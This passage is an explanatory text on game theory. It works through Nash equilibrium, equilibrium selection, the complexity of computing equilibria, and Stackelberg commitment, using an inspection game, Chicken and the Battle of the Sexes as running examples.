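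In the inspection game, a pair of mixed strategies is a point (*p*, *q*) in a square with sides of length 1. Nash defined a function that moves each point towards strategies that would do better. For each pure strategy *i*, let the gain *g*ᵢ be the extra payoff the player would get by switching to it from their current mixture, or 0 if there would be no extra payoff. The new probability of strategy *i* is

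*x*′ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ) / (1 + Σₖ *g*ₖ),

where the division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Suppose the company inspects with probability 0.2 and the buyer cheats with probability 0.5, so that the company expects −4.7 and the buyer −5. The company would get −3.5 by always inspecting, a gain of 1.2, so its inspection probability moves to (0.2 + 1.2) / 2.2, or about 0.64. The buyer would gain 5 by always complying, so her probability of cheating moves to 0.5 / 6, or about 0.08.

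This function is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it maps some point to itself. We still have to show that such a point is an equilibrium. At least one of the pure strategies that a mixture uses earns no more than the mixture. The gain for that strategy is 0, so its new probability is *x*ᵢ / (1 + Σₖ *g*ₖ). Its probability doesn't change at this point, so the sum of all the gains must be 0, and no pure strategy does better than the mixture. The same argument applies to the other player, so the two mixtures are best responses to each other.

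The proof doesn't provide a practical way to find an equilibrium. Applying Nash's function repeatedly may not converge to one.

### More than one equilibrium

In a game that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa called the Battle of the Sexes in 1957, two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Suppose Ana prefers a concert and Ben prefers a film, and they have to choose without speaking to each other:

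| | Ben: Concert | Ben: Film |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: Concert** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana: Film** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Going to the concert together and going to the film together are both equilibria. The indifference rule gives a third, in which each player picks their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then go to different events five times out of nine, and each has a Nash payoff of 2/3. Both would be better off in either of the other equilibria.

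Chicken also has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other doesn't. *Non-Cooperative Games* gives a third, in which each driver tosses a fair coin to decide whether to swerve. Each driver's expected payoff is then 1.5, and they crash a quarter of the time. Robert Wilson proved in 1971 that almost all games have an odd number of equilibria.

As in Chicken, strategies from different equilibria don't necessarily form an equilibrium together. If Ana goes to the concert expecting the first equilibrium and Ben goes to the film expecting the second, both get 0, although each could have guaranteed 2/3 by choosing their own favourite with probability 1/3. Hargreaves Heap and Seven count this against Nash equilibrium as a guide to action, because a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can be sure of the security level only if the other player has the same equilibrium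 in mind.

Ana and Ben can solve their problem by talking beforehand. If they agree to meet at the film, neither gains by breaking the agreement, so they don't need a contract. If they can't talk, they may still share a habit or notice something that makes one option stand out. Thomas Schelling called such an option a *focal point* in 1960.

The payoffs themselves may also favour one equilibrium. Suppose Ana now gets 4 instead of 2 when they both go to the concert. Comparing the players' total payoffs, 5 at the concert and 3 at the film, makes no sense when the units are arbitrary. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 criterion of *risk dominance* instead multiplies the two players' losses from switching alone. At the concert, Ana would lose 4 and Ben 1, so the product is 4. At the film, the losses are 1 and 2, so the product is 2. The concert has the larger product, so it risk-dominates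 the film. Changing the units of one player's payoffs multiplies both products by the same number, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

The mixed equilibrium moves the other way. To keep Ana indifferent, Ben must now go to the concert with probability 1/5 instead of 1/3, while Ana's probabilities stay the same. So in this equilibrium, the more she likes the concert, the less likely he is to go. The inspection game has the same effect, but it's less plausible here because a small doubt is enough to push both players towards a pure-strategy equilibrium, which the inspection game doesn't have. If Ana thought Ben was slightly more likely than 1/5 to go to the concert, she would go for certain, and if he realised this, so would he.

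### What must the players know?

It might seem that two rational players who know each other's payoffs must end up in an equilibrium. Sometimes they do. In a game that Conitzer uses, the payoffs are:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

U strictly dominates D, so a rational row player chooses U without thinking about the column player. If the column player knows the row player's payoffs and knows that the row player is rational, she expects U and chooses L. (U, L) is the only equilibrium, and each player gets 1.

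In larger games, this reasoning may take more rounds. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's game with the rows U, M and D, the cautious row player used M only to guard against column R, which a rational column player never chooses. M isn't dominated while R is still possible. Once the row player rules out R, M earns only 1 and is strictly dominated by the mixture of U and D that earns 12/7 against both remaining columns. A row player who knows the column player's payoffs and trusts the column player to be rational therefore never uses M. Each further round of deletion requires another layer of knowledge about what the other player knows, and common knowledge includes all of these layers.

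In 1984, B. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently defined a strategy as *rationalizable* if it is a best response to some belief about the opponent's choice, where that belief allows only strategies that are themselves best responses to some belief of the opponent's, and so on without end. In two-player games, the rationalizable strategies are those that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies, including strategies dominated only by a mixed strategy. If the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge, each player will choose a rationalizable strategy, but these assumptions don't determine which one.

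Common knowledge that both players are rational does not rule out any outcome in the inspection game. A buyer could reason, "I'll cheat, because the company won't inspect. It won't inspect because it expects me to comply. It expects me to comply because it thinks I expect an inspection, and it thinks that because it thinks I think it expects me to cheat." She can extend this chain forever without assuming that anyone reasons badly. Similar chains support complying, inspecting and not inspecting. In the Battle of the Sexes, Ana and Ben can both be rational, each know that the other is, and still spend the evening apart.

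Each player in these stories has a reasonable belief about the other, but the two beliefs don't form an equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem excludes such cases by also assuming that each player knows what the other expects. Suppose the buyer thinks the company will inspect with probability *p*, the company thinks she will cheat with probability *q*, and each knows what the other thinks. The company knows her payoffs and knows that she is rational, so any action it thinks she might take must be a best response to *p*. Likewise, any action she thinks the company might take must be a best response to *q*. So *p* and *q* form an equilibrium, which means *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.2. With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger needed stronger assumptions, including common knowledge of the players' beliefs.

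Knowing the other player's beliefs is a demanding requirement, and players can't get this knowledge from a payoff table when more than one belief is reasonable. They may get it from an agreement or from experience. If the company and the buyers have both seen figures for the whole industry, the company may know how often buyers cheat, the buyers may know how often companies inspect, and each side may know that the other has seen the figures. The requirement is easier to meet in a game with only one equilibrium, but even there the players have to expect each other to reason in terms of equilibrium.

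### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

If we know which pure strategies each player uses, the indifference rule gives linear equations and inequalities for the probabilities, which a computer solves quickly. The hard part is finding those strategies. A game with two strategies per player has 9 combinations to try, but a game with 20 strategies per player has about a trillion. The best-known method, which Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964, avoids trying them all, but Conitzer notes that it needs exponential time on some families of games.

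Computer scientists have good reason to think that no method for finding an equilibrium is always fast. Work by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and by Chen, Deng and Teng in the 2000s proved that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution certainly exists but may be hard to find. The standard example is a huge network of points joined by arrows, in which each point has at most one arrow coming in and one going out. Given a point with an arrow out and none in, the problem is to find another point where a path starts or ends. The path from the given point must end somewhere, but following it might take impractically long. A PPAD-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has proved that such a method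 is impossible.

Questions about particular equilibria are harder still, as far as anyone knows. According to Conitzer, it is *NP-complete*, like many of the best-known hard problems in computing, to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which a given pure strategy has positive probability, or one in which the players' payoffs add up to more than a given number. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) describes how, with three players, every equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities even if all the payoffs are whole numbers or fractions, so a computer can't write one down exactly as a fraction.

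This has led some people to doubt Nash equilibrium as a prediction, because they think players can't be expected to find what computers can't. The argument doesn't apply to small tables like the inspection game, which we solved with two equations. Maximin strategies are easy to compute, but, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven acknowledge, that alone doesn't make them a better description of behaviour.

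Several results from 2026 relate to the problem, but none gives a fast way to find an exact equilibrium. *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026) uses the PPAD-completeness theorem to show that it is also PPAD-complete to find an equilibrium in which both players use all of their pure best responses.

Researchers have made more progress on approximate equilibria. In an *ε-approximate equilibrium*, neither player could gain more than ε by switching strategies, with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For fifteen years, the smallest ε that any known polynomial-time method could guarantee was about 0.339. It then fell to 1/3, and in October 2026 Li and Li lowered it to about 0.310 with a method that OpenAI's programming agent Codex helped to design and analyse.

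An error of 0.31 is still large. The company's payoffs in the inspection game run from −10 to 0, so it could be losing 3.1 by not switching, which is more than its expected loss in the exact equilibrium. The buyer's payoffs run from −90 to 10. If the company does not inspect and the buyer complies, she could gain 10 by cheating, which is a tenth of that range, so this pair of choices is a 0.1-approximate equilibrium. But in the exact equilibrium she cheats a fifth of the time.

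Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found a slower method in 2003 that works for any fixed error ε, however small. They proved that in some approximate equilibrium each player uses only about log *N* / ε² of their *N* pure strategies, so a computer can find one by searching all combinations of that size. The running time is about *N* to the power of log *N* / ε², which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used an OpenAI model to show that, if two conjectures about PPAD are true, essentially no faster method exists when the error shrinks as the game grows.

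One of the two conjectures, the PCP conjecture for PPAD, is that finding even a rough equilibrium, in which a small share of the players may be far from a best response, is PPAD-hard in certain games with many players. An internal OpenAI model has since proved it, in a paper listed in *OpenAI Math* (2026) as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". The other is that the network problem takes roughly exponential time. It is modelled on the exponential time hypothesis, an older conjecture about a basic problem in logic, which AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in 2026. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, explain that this does not refute the PPAD version, because the new algorithms for the logic problem reduce the exponent by only a small factor and the PPAD conjecture already allows for reductions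 of that size.

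## What changes if one player commits first and the other sees the commitment?

In the equilibrium of the inspection game, the company inspects one time in ten, the buyer cheats one time in five, and the company's payoff is −2. If the company instead publishes an inspection rate slightly above one in ten before the buyer decides, and can't change it afterward, cheating loses her money on average. She therefore complies every time, and the company gets about −0.1. The company inspects almost exactly as often as before, but the buyer can now rely on the inspections. Without the commitment, the company would want to drop them as soon as it was sure she would comply.

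The company is now the leader, and the buyer is the follower. The basic model assumes that the leader can't back out and that the follower sees the commitment correctly, but either assumption may be false in practice.

### From Stackelberg to Schelling and Maschler

Von Stackelberg introduced this order of moves in 1934 in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (Market Form and Equilibrium). In Cournot's earlier model, two firms choose at the same time how much to produce. Von Stackelberg let one firm choose first and argued that a firm gains from being able to commit to a quantity. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, call this perhaps the first model of commitment in game theory.

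Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the same device in 1944 to explain what good play means in a zero-sum game. They imagined that one player has to choose a mixed strategy first and that the other replies knowing the probabilities, but not the result of the draw. The leader gains nothing by going first, because whatever helps the follower hurts the leader, and the minimax theorem shows that the leader doesn't lose anything either.

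Thomas Schelling did the most to develop the idea that binding yourself can be a strength, writing in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the power to constrain an adversary "may depend on the power to bind oneself". In Chicken, for example, if one driver visibly locks her steering wheel, the other can only choose between swerving, which gives him 1, and crashing, which gives him 0. He swerves and she gets 3. If she could still swerve, she would get 3 only if he happened to believe that she wouldn't.

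Maschler (1966), *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, brought commitment to mixed strategies into general-sum games. It studies inspections, in which one player has promised to do something and the other may check from time to time. Maschler assumed that the inspector can announce a mixed strategy in advance, but that the other player can't openly threaten to break the promise. The buyer would also like to lead. If she could bind herself to cheating 19% of the time, the company's best response would be not to inspect, and she would get 1.9 instead of 0. But she has just signed the contract, so she can hardly announce a plan to break it.

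### Committing to a choice, to a mixture, or to the result of a coin toss

Conitzer's game, in which each player gets 1 in the only equilibrium, shows why it matters what the leader commits to:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose the row player can commit to a pure strategy. If he commits to U, the column player chooses L and he gets 1. If he commits to D, she gets 0 from L and 1 from R, so she chooses R and he gets 2. D is strictly dominated, giving him 1 less than U whatever she does. But committing to D changes her choice from L to R, which raises his payoff by 2. Conitzer points out that just saying "I'll play D" doesn't work. The row player could still switch to U and gain 1, so she would expect this and choose L.

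He can do even better by committing to a mixed strategy. If he plays U with probability *p*, she gets *p* from L and 1 − *p* from R, so she prefers R as long as *p* is below 1/2. His payoff is then

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

With *p* = 0.49 he gets 2.49, and with *p* = 0.499 he gets 2.499. At exactly 1/2 she is indifferent, and he gets 2.5 if she chooses R. Above 1/2 she switches to L, and he gets no more than 1.

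Committing to an even mixture differs from tossing a coin to decide which pure strategy to commit to. If he tosses the coin in front of her and commits to the result, she chooses L after U, which gives him 1, and R after D, which gives him 2. His average is 1.5, although he plays U and D exactly as often as before. He can no longer get his highest payoff, which requires him to play U and her to play R, because she never chooses R once she has seen U. Randomising over pure commitments can't beat the best pure commitment, since an average of 1 and 2 is never more than 2.

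The value of a commitment depends on what the follower can observe. Sauerberg and Oesterheld distinguish followers who see the leader's actual move from those who see only how often the leader has chosen each action in the long run, such as a buyer who knows only the company's audit rate. Randomising is useless against the first kind. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel suggests that an inspector could use a roulette wheel or a similar device with probabilities that others can verify.

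The gain over D is an example of a general result. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that if the leader's best commitment in a generic game is a pure strategy, that strategy and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. In a generic game, the follower has only one best response to a pure commitment, and it stays the same if the leader moves a little probability to another row. If another row earned more against that reply, the leader could do better by sometimes playing it. Against R, U earns more than D, so the row player gains by mixing in some U and keeps gaining as she adds more, until the column player is about to switch. A leader in a generic game can therefore earn more than every Nash equilibrium offers only by randomising.

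### One linear program for each reply

For larger tables, the leader needs a systematic method. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published one in 2006. It uses the fact that the follower has no need to randomise, since she always has a pure best response, and a mixture of several gives the leader only an average of what they give separately. So the leader can take the follower's pure strategies one at a time and ask, "If I want this reply, what is the best commitment that makes it a best response?" For column *j*, the answer comes from a linear program:

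maximise Σᵢ *x*ᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ subject to

- Σᵢ *x*ᵢ *b*ᵢⱼ ≥ Σᵢ *x*ᵢ *b*ᵢₖ for every column *k*,
- Σᵢ *x*ᵢ = 1,
- *x*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every row *i*.

The first condition requires that the follower do at least as well with *j* as with any other column. The leader solves one program per column and picks the commitment with the highest payoff. In Conitzer's game, let *p* be the probability that the leader plays U. The program for L requires *p* to be at least 1/2, and the leader's payoff is *p*, so the maximum is 1, at *p* = 1. The program for R requires *p* to be at most 1/2, and the leader's payoff is 2 + *p*, so the maximum is 2.5, at *p* = 1/2. The leader therefore commits to playing U with probability 1/2, and the follower plays R.

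Some programs may have no solution, because some columns are never a best response, but at least one program always has a solution.

A maximin strategy has to guard against every column. In this program, the leader's payoff matters only in the column that the follower will choose, which depends on the follower's own payoffs. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the leader's strategy need not be a best response to the follower's.

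If the table has *m* rows and *n* columns, there are *n* programs, each with *m* variables and about *n* conditions. A computer can solve all of them in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium, so computing the best commitment seems easier than computing what happens without one.

A cruder method is to try a grid of possible commitments and work out the follower's reply to each. Conitzer notes that the grid grows exponentially with the number of rows. With 20 rows and probabilities in steps of one per cent, it contains about 5 × 10²¹ mixtures, and the best commitment may lie between grid points.

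Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, show that the separate programs can be combined into one. The leader draws a pair of actions, one for each player, from a distribution that the follower knows, and recommends to the follower her action in the pair without revealing his own. He chooses the distribution that gives him the highest expected payoff among those where following the recommendation is always best for her. In Conitzer's game, he draws (U, R) and (D, R) with probability 1/2 each. The recommendation is always R, so she learns nothing about his move from it, and the scheme is the even mixture of U and D again. Conitzer and Korzhyk prove that in every two-player game one of the best schemes always makes the same recommendation. With three or more players, the leader may gain by varying the recommendations.

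A computer can solve a linear program quickly for its size, but the programs that find the best commitment can be too large to solve in practice. Kroer (2022), in *Stackelberg equilibrium and Security Games*, describes an airport that assigns patrols to vulnerable places while an attacker watches. With 10 patrols and 100 places, the payoff matrix has about 17 trillion rows, one for each possible assignment. But the attacker cares only about the probability that the place she attacks is guarded. If each patrol guards one place, the airport can choose these probabilities directly with a much smaller program, then find a mixture of assignments that produces them. If a patrol can cover several places, this shortcut fails and the problem becomes NP-hard. Committing against a follower who may be one of several types with different payoffs is also NP-hard.

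### The inspector as leader

If the company commits to inspecting with probability *p*, the buyer expects 0 from complying and 10 − 100*p* from cheating.

| Inspection probability | Buyer's payoff from cheating | Buyer's best response | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Cheat | −10 |
| 0.09 | 1 | Cheat | −9.64 |
| 0.10 | 0 | Either | −0.1 if she complies, −9.6 if she cheats |
| 0.11 | −1 | Comply | −0.11 |
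| 1 | −90 | Comply | −1 |

The company's payoff rises slowly as *p* approaches 0.1, jumps by 9.5 when she stops cheating, and then falls slowly because further inspections cost money without preventing any more cheating. The two linear programs give the same answer. If the company wants her to cheat, *p* can be at most 0.1 and the best payoff is −9.6. If it wants her to comply, *p* must be at least 0.1 and the best payoff is −0.1.

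The company therefore commits to the same mixture that it uses in the Nash equilibrium, and the buyer gets 0 either way. The company gains 1.9 because the buyer changes her behaviour. In the Nash equilibrium, she has to cheat one time in five to keep the company willing to inspect, but a company that has committed will inspect at the same rate even if she never cheats.

Commitment also changes the effect of a heavier penalty, which doesn't reduce cheating when the company can't commit. When the company can commit, the buyer already doesn't cheat, but a heavier penalty lets the company deter cheating with fewer inspections. If the buyer's loss from being caught rises from 90 to 190, the company needs to inspect only one time in twenty, and its payoff rises from −0.1 to −0.05.

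With commitment, the company's payoff from catching a cheat doesn't matter, because it never catches one. Suppose this payoff is −12 instead of −6. "Do not inspect" then strictly dominates "inspect", so without commitment the company never inspects, the buyer always cheats, and the company gets −10. With commitment, the company can still get −0.1. As in Conitzer's game, the leader benefits from a dominated strategy that would be useless in simultaneous play.

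Deterrence is less complete if the inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over time and the buyer can count them. Suppose there are two months and one inspection, and the buyer can cheat at most once. Undetected cheating gives her 1 and the company −1. If the company catches her, she gets −2 and the company −0.5. In von Stengel's analysis, the company commits to inspecting in the first month with probability 1/4 and otherwise in the second. Cheating in the first month gives her 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4 on average. Waiting gives her the same, because with probability 1/4 the company has already used its inspection and she can cheat safely in the second month. She therefore complies while the inspection remains and cheats only after it has been used. The company's payoff is −1/4 on average, compared with −2/3 if it uses the same inspection probabilities without commitment.

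### When the follower is indifferent

At an inspection rate of exactly 0.1, the buyer has no reason to prefer complying, and the company's payoff depends on what she does. There are two standard ways to deal with such ties. In a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, an indifferent follower chooses the reply that the leader prefers. If BR(*x*) is the set of the follower's pure best responses to the commitment *x*, the leader gets

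max over *x* of max over *j* in BR(*x*) of Σᵢ *x*ᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ.

In a *weak Stackelberg equilibrium*, an indifferent follower chooses the reply that is worst for the leader, so the inner "max" becomes "min".

A strong equilibrium always exists, but Kroer uses the inspection game to show that a weak one may not. If the buyer cheats when indifferent, the company has to inspect with probability above 0.1 to deter cheating. For any such probability, a slightly lower one that is still above 0.1 would be better. So there is no best commitment, although the company can get a payoff as close to −0.1 as it likes. The *commitment value* is the payoff that the leader can secure or come arbitrarily close to. Here it is −0.1 however the buyer breaks ties.

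The same approach works in most games. Suppose the leader wants reply *j*, but the follower is indifferent between *j* and *k*. If *j* is the follower's only best response to some other mixture *z*, the leader can put a small weight ε on *z* and 1 − ε on the original mixture. The advantage of *j* over *k* is then ε times its advantage against *z*, which is positive. If the company starts at 0.1 and takes *z* to be certain inspection, then ε = 0.01 gives an inspection rate of 0.109. The buyer now loses 0.9 on average by cheating, and the company's payoff falls from −0.1 to −0.109. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, call a reply that the leader can bring about in this way *inducible*.

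In a generic game, every pure strategy that is ever a best response is inducible, so the strong and weak rules give the leader the same value. In other games, the exceptions are best responses that the follower's other strategies weakly dominate, and those that always give the follower the same payoff as another strategy. Suppose the company could only take back the buyer's gains, so that a cheat who is caught gets 0 instead of −90. Cheating would then weakly dominate complying. Even if the company inspected every time, she would only be indifferent, so it could never make her strictly prefer to comply. Its payoff would be −1 if she complied and −6 if she cheated, so its commitment value is only −6. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that the payoffs a leader can get in equilibrium always form an interval, which in this example runs from −6 to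 −1. In a generic game, the interval is a single point.

Maschler simply assumed that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Leonardos and Melolidakis doubt that either this rule or its opposite follows from the follower's rationality, since an indifferent player has no reason to help or harm anyone. Rudolf Avenhaus, Akira Okada and Shmuel Zamir found a better argument, which uses *subgame perfect equilibrium*. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the players' strategies would also be best responses to each other from any later point that the game could reach. If the buyer planned to cheat in response to a rate of exactly 0.1, the company would have no best commitment, and there would be no such equilibrium. So in equilibrium she must comply when indifferent. But this only shows what must be true if the players are in equilibrium, and it gives a real buyer no motive to comply.

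### Mixed commitments are fragile

Even if the two rules give the same value, they can give very different payoffs for a particular commitment. At 0.1, an indifferent buyer who decides to cheat costs the company 9.5. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) calls an optimal commitment *unstable* if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off, and *stable* otherwise. The paper proves that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single optimal commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

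The inspection game shows why. The buyer's best response is to cheat at any inspection rate from 0 to 0.1 and to comply at any rate from 0.1 to 1. Within each range, the company's payoff is linear in the rate, so it is highest at one end, which must be 0, 0.1 or 1. The rates 0 and 1 are pure strategies. At 0.1 the buyer is indifferent, so that rate could be stable only if the company got exactly the same payoff from both of her replies, which has probability zero when payoffs are random. With more strategies, the ranges become regions with many corners, but the argument is the same.

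In Chicken, the optimal commitment is pure and stable. If one driver commits to going straight, the other strictly prefers to swerve, and the leader gets 3, the highest payoff in the table. In Conitzer's game, the optimal commitment is mixed and unstable. The row player commits to an even mixture, which leaves the column player indifferent between L and R, and gets 2.5 if she chooses R but only 0.5 if she chooses L.

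Bulinski and colleagues also prove part of the result for any fixed follower payoffs. If the leader's payoffs are random, the optimal commitment is unique and is either pure or both mixed and unstable. A pure commitment can be unstable too, because the follower's payoffs may contain ties. Being generic in the usual sense is not quite enough for uniqueness. Leonardos and Melolidakis give a generic game with three rows in which an even mixture of the first two rows and a pure commitment to the third both earn 3.5.

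When several replies are equally good for the follower, the gap between the leader's payoffs from the best and worst of them is usually not tiny. Bulinski and colleagues draw the leader's payoffs uniformly at random between −*W* and *W*. The probability that the optimal commitment is mixed and the gap is at most Δ is then at most a constant times Δ/*W*, where the constant depends only on the number of strategies.

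A company facing a perfectly rational buyer can fix this by inspecting at a rate of 0.11, which lowers its payoff by only 0.01 and makes the buyer lose 1 on average if she cheats. The theorem is a bigger worry when followers make mistakes or don't care much about small losses. At a rate of 0.101, the buyer loses only 0.1 on average by cheating, which may not be enough to deter her. One solution is the *robust Stackelberg equilibrium* developed by Gan and colleagues, which assumes that the follower may choose any reply whose payoff is within some margin δ of the best one, and will choose whichever of these is worst for the leader. For a margin of 5, the company has to inspect slightly more than 15% of the time, and its payoff is about −0.15, which is still far better than −2.

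The leader may also be unable to make the adjustment. If the company has only enough staff to inspect a tenth of its buyers, it can't raise the rate to 0.11. Its payoff under the strong rule is still −0.1, but it can guarantee only −9.6. Bulinski and colleagues note that in security games, limits on how a defender can deploy its patrols may likewise prevent it from inducing the reply it wants.

### A solution of the same game, or a different game?

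Theorists who regard commitment as a change of game would draw Conitzer's example with pure commitment as a tree in which the leader chooses U or D and the follower then chooses L or R. The follower's best reply is L after U and R after D, so the leader chooses D. This is an ordinary subgame perfect equilibrium, so these theorists need no further solution concept. Mixed commitments work the same way if the tree has one branch for every possible mixture.

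Conitzer objects that the tree for mixed commitments has infinitely many branches, so nobody can write it down in full, and that it doesn't show the linear programs that solve the problem quickly. The tree also makes simple comparisons awkward. In 2011, Korzhyk and colleagues studied security games in which a patrol that can guard a set of places can also guard any subset of it. They proved that every optimal commitment for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. This result compares two solutions of one game if commitment is a way of solving the original table, but otherwise it compares the solutions of two different games.

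Conitzer also argues that game theorists already make an exception of this kind for *correlated equilibrium*, which Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, the players receive signals before they choose, and neither can gain by ignoring their own signal. For example, Ana and Ben could toss a coin together and go to the concert if it lands heads and to the film if it lands tails, which gives each of them 1.5 on average. This is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game that includes the coin toss, but theorists usually treat correlated equilibrium as a separate solution concept because it is easier to compute and reason about that way.

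Leonardos and Melolidakis propose the commitment value as a solution for general-sum games. They see it as the natural successor to the security level, because a leader can guarantee it against a rational opponent, whereas the security level holds against any opponent. In the inspection game, assuming a rational opponent raises the company's guarantee from −6 to −0.1.

Conitzer grants that the game tree may make commitment easier to justify in terms of what the players know, since they don't have to guess each other's expectations as they would in a simultaneous game. But this is true only because one player really does move first, which the payoff table doesn't show.

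The table also doesn't show which player should lead. Leonardos and Melolidakis regard the problem of ties as settled by von Stengel and Zamir's work, but say that nobody has conclusively answered this second objection. In the inspection game, the company's commitment value is −0.1 and the buyer's is 2, which she approaches by committing to cheat slightly less than one time in five. Each player has to lead to get their commitment value, so they can't both get it. If both act as leader, with the company inspecting one time in ten and the buyer cheating one time in five, they play the Nash equilibrium, where the company gets −2 and the buyer gets 0.

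## How do the three payoffs rank, and who gains from commitment?

The company in the inspection game gets −6 if it insists on a guarantee, −2 in the Nash equilibrium and −0.1 as leader. Other games put the three payoffs in the same order. If *v* is a player's security level, *N* their payoff in any Nash equilibrium and *S* their commitment value, then in every generic two-player game

*v* ≤ *N* ≤ *S*.

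In some games two or all three of the payoffs are equal.

### Why the payoffs rank in this order

A maximin strategy earns at least *v* against anything the opponent does, including the opponent's equilibrium strategy. A player's own equilibrium strategy is a best response to the opponent's, so it earns at least as much, and *N* is at least *v*. This argument also works in games with ties and with any number of players. It doesn't show that the equilibrium strategy is safe, since the company expects −2 only if the buyer also plays her equilibrium strategy.

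The second inequality is harder to establish than the first. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (2025) calls it the general insight of economic theory that someone who can commit can replicate any action he would take without commitment. But a leader who commits to his equilibrium strategy can't ensure that the follower plays hers. If the company commits to its equilibrium inspection rate of 0.1, the buyer is indifferent, and if she then cheats every time, the company gets −9.6.

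To fix this, suppose (*x*, *y*) is a Nash equilibrium and the leader commits to *x*. Every pure strategy that *y* uses is a best response to *x*, and *N* is a weighted average of the leader's payoffs against these strategies. So at least one strategy, say *j*, gives him *N* or more. In a generic game, *j* is inducible, so he can change *x* very slightly and make *j* the follower's only best response. He then gets as close as he likes to his payoff from *x* and *j*, so *S* is at least *N*.

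For the company, the average is

0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × (−9.6) = −2.

In equilibrium the player has to accept the good and bad replies in these proportions, but as leader it can get the good reply every time.

### Games with ties

If a game has ties, the leader may be unable to induce some best responses, and a Nash payoff can then exceed the commitment value. Von Stengel and Zamir prove a weaker ranking for such games. The leader's equilibrium payoffs form an interval that starts at the commitment value. The lowest Nash payoff never exceeds the commitment value, and the highest Nash payoff never exceeds the upper end of the interval.

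Suppose again that a cheat who is caught gets 0 instead of −90, so that the company's interval runs from −6 to −1. If the buyer has any chance of escaping inspection, it cheats, and the company then does better by inspecting. In every Nash equilibrium, therefore, the company inspects with certainty, which leaves the buyer indifferent, and the buyer cheats with some probability *q*. Inspecting is worthwhile only if *q* is at least 0.2. The company's payoff is −1 − 5*q*, so its Nash payoffs run from −6 to −2. The company might get −2 in simultaneous play, but as leader it can be sure only of −6.

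The upper bound follows from the earlier argument. If an indifferent follower chooses the reply that the leader prefers, the leader gets at least his payoff from *j*. The proof of the lower bound starts by deleting the follower's weakly dominated strategies. The smaller game still has a Nash equilibrium, which is also an equilibrium of the original game because the follower always has a best response among the remaining strategies. If no two of these strategies give her the same payoff against every leader strategy, each one that is a best response to some commitment is inducible, so the leader can secure at least his payoff in this equilibrium. A slightly longer argument covers the case where two strategies do give her identical payoffs.

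### The leader also does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium

A shared signal can help players to coordinate, so the best correlated equilibrium may give a player more than any Nash equilibrium. To define one exactly, imagine a mediator who draws a cell of the table, choosing row *i* and column *j* with probability *z*ᵢⱼ. The mediator tells the row player only the row and the column player only the column. The probabilities form a *correlated equilibrium* if neither player gains by disobeying. For the column player, this means that

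Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ *b*ᵢⱼ ≥ Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ *b*ᵢₖ

for every recommended column *j* and every alternative *k*. The row player's condition is similar. A Nash equilibrium is the special case *z*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ, in which a player's recommendation reveals nothing about the other's.

In Chicken, the mediator could choose with equal probability between "both swerve", "only the first driver swerves" and "only the second driver swerves". A driver who hears "go straight" knows that the other will swerve, so he obeys. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving then gives him (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, and going straight gives him (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, so he can't gain by disobeying. Each driver gets 2 on average, compared with 1.5 in the equilibrium where each tosses a coin to decide.

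Von Stengel and Zamir show that leading also gives the leader at least his payoff in a correlated equilibrium. That payoff is an average over the recommendations the follower might receive. Let *j* be the recommendation with the highest expected payoff for the leader. He can commit to playing each row with the probability the follower would infer from hearing *j*. By the follower's equilibrium condition above, *j* is a best response to this mixture. In a generic game the leader can induce her to play *j*, which gives him at least the average.

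When the second driver hears "swerve", the first is equally likely to swerve or go straight and expects 2.5. When the second driver hears "go straight", the first gets 1. The average is 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2. The first driver could instead commit to going straight slightly more than half the time and get slightly more than 2.5, or commit to always going straight and get 3. The proof uses only the follower's condition. The leader's condition, which keeps him from disobeying his own recommendation, is unnecessary once he has committed.

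### Where the guarantee fails

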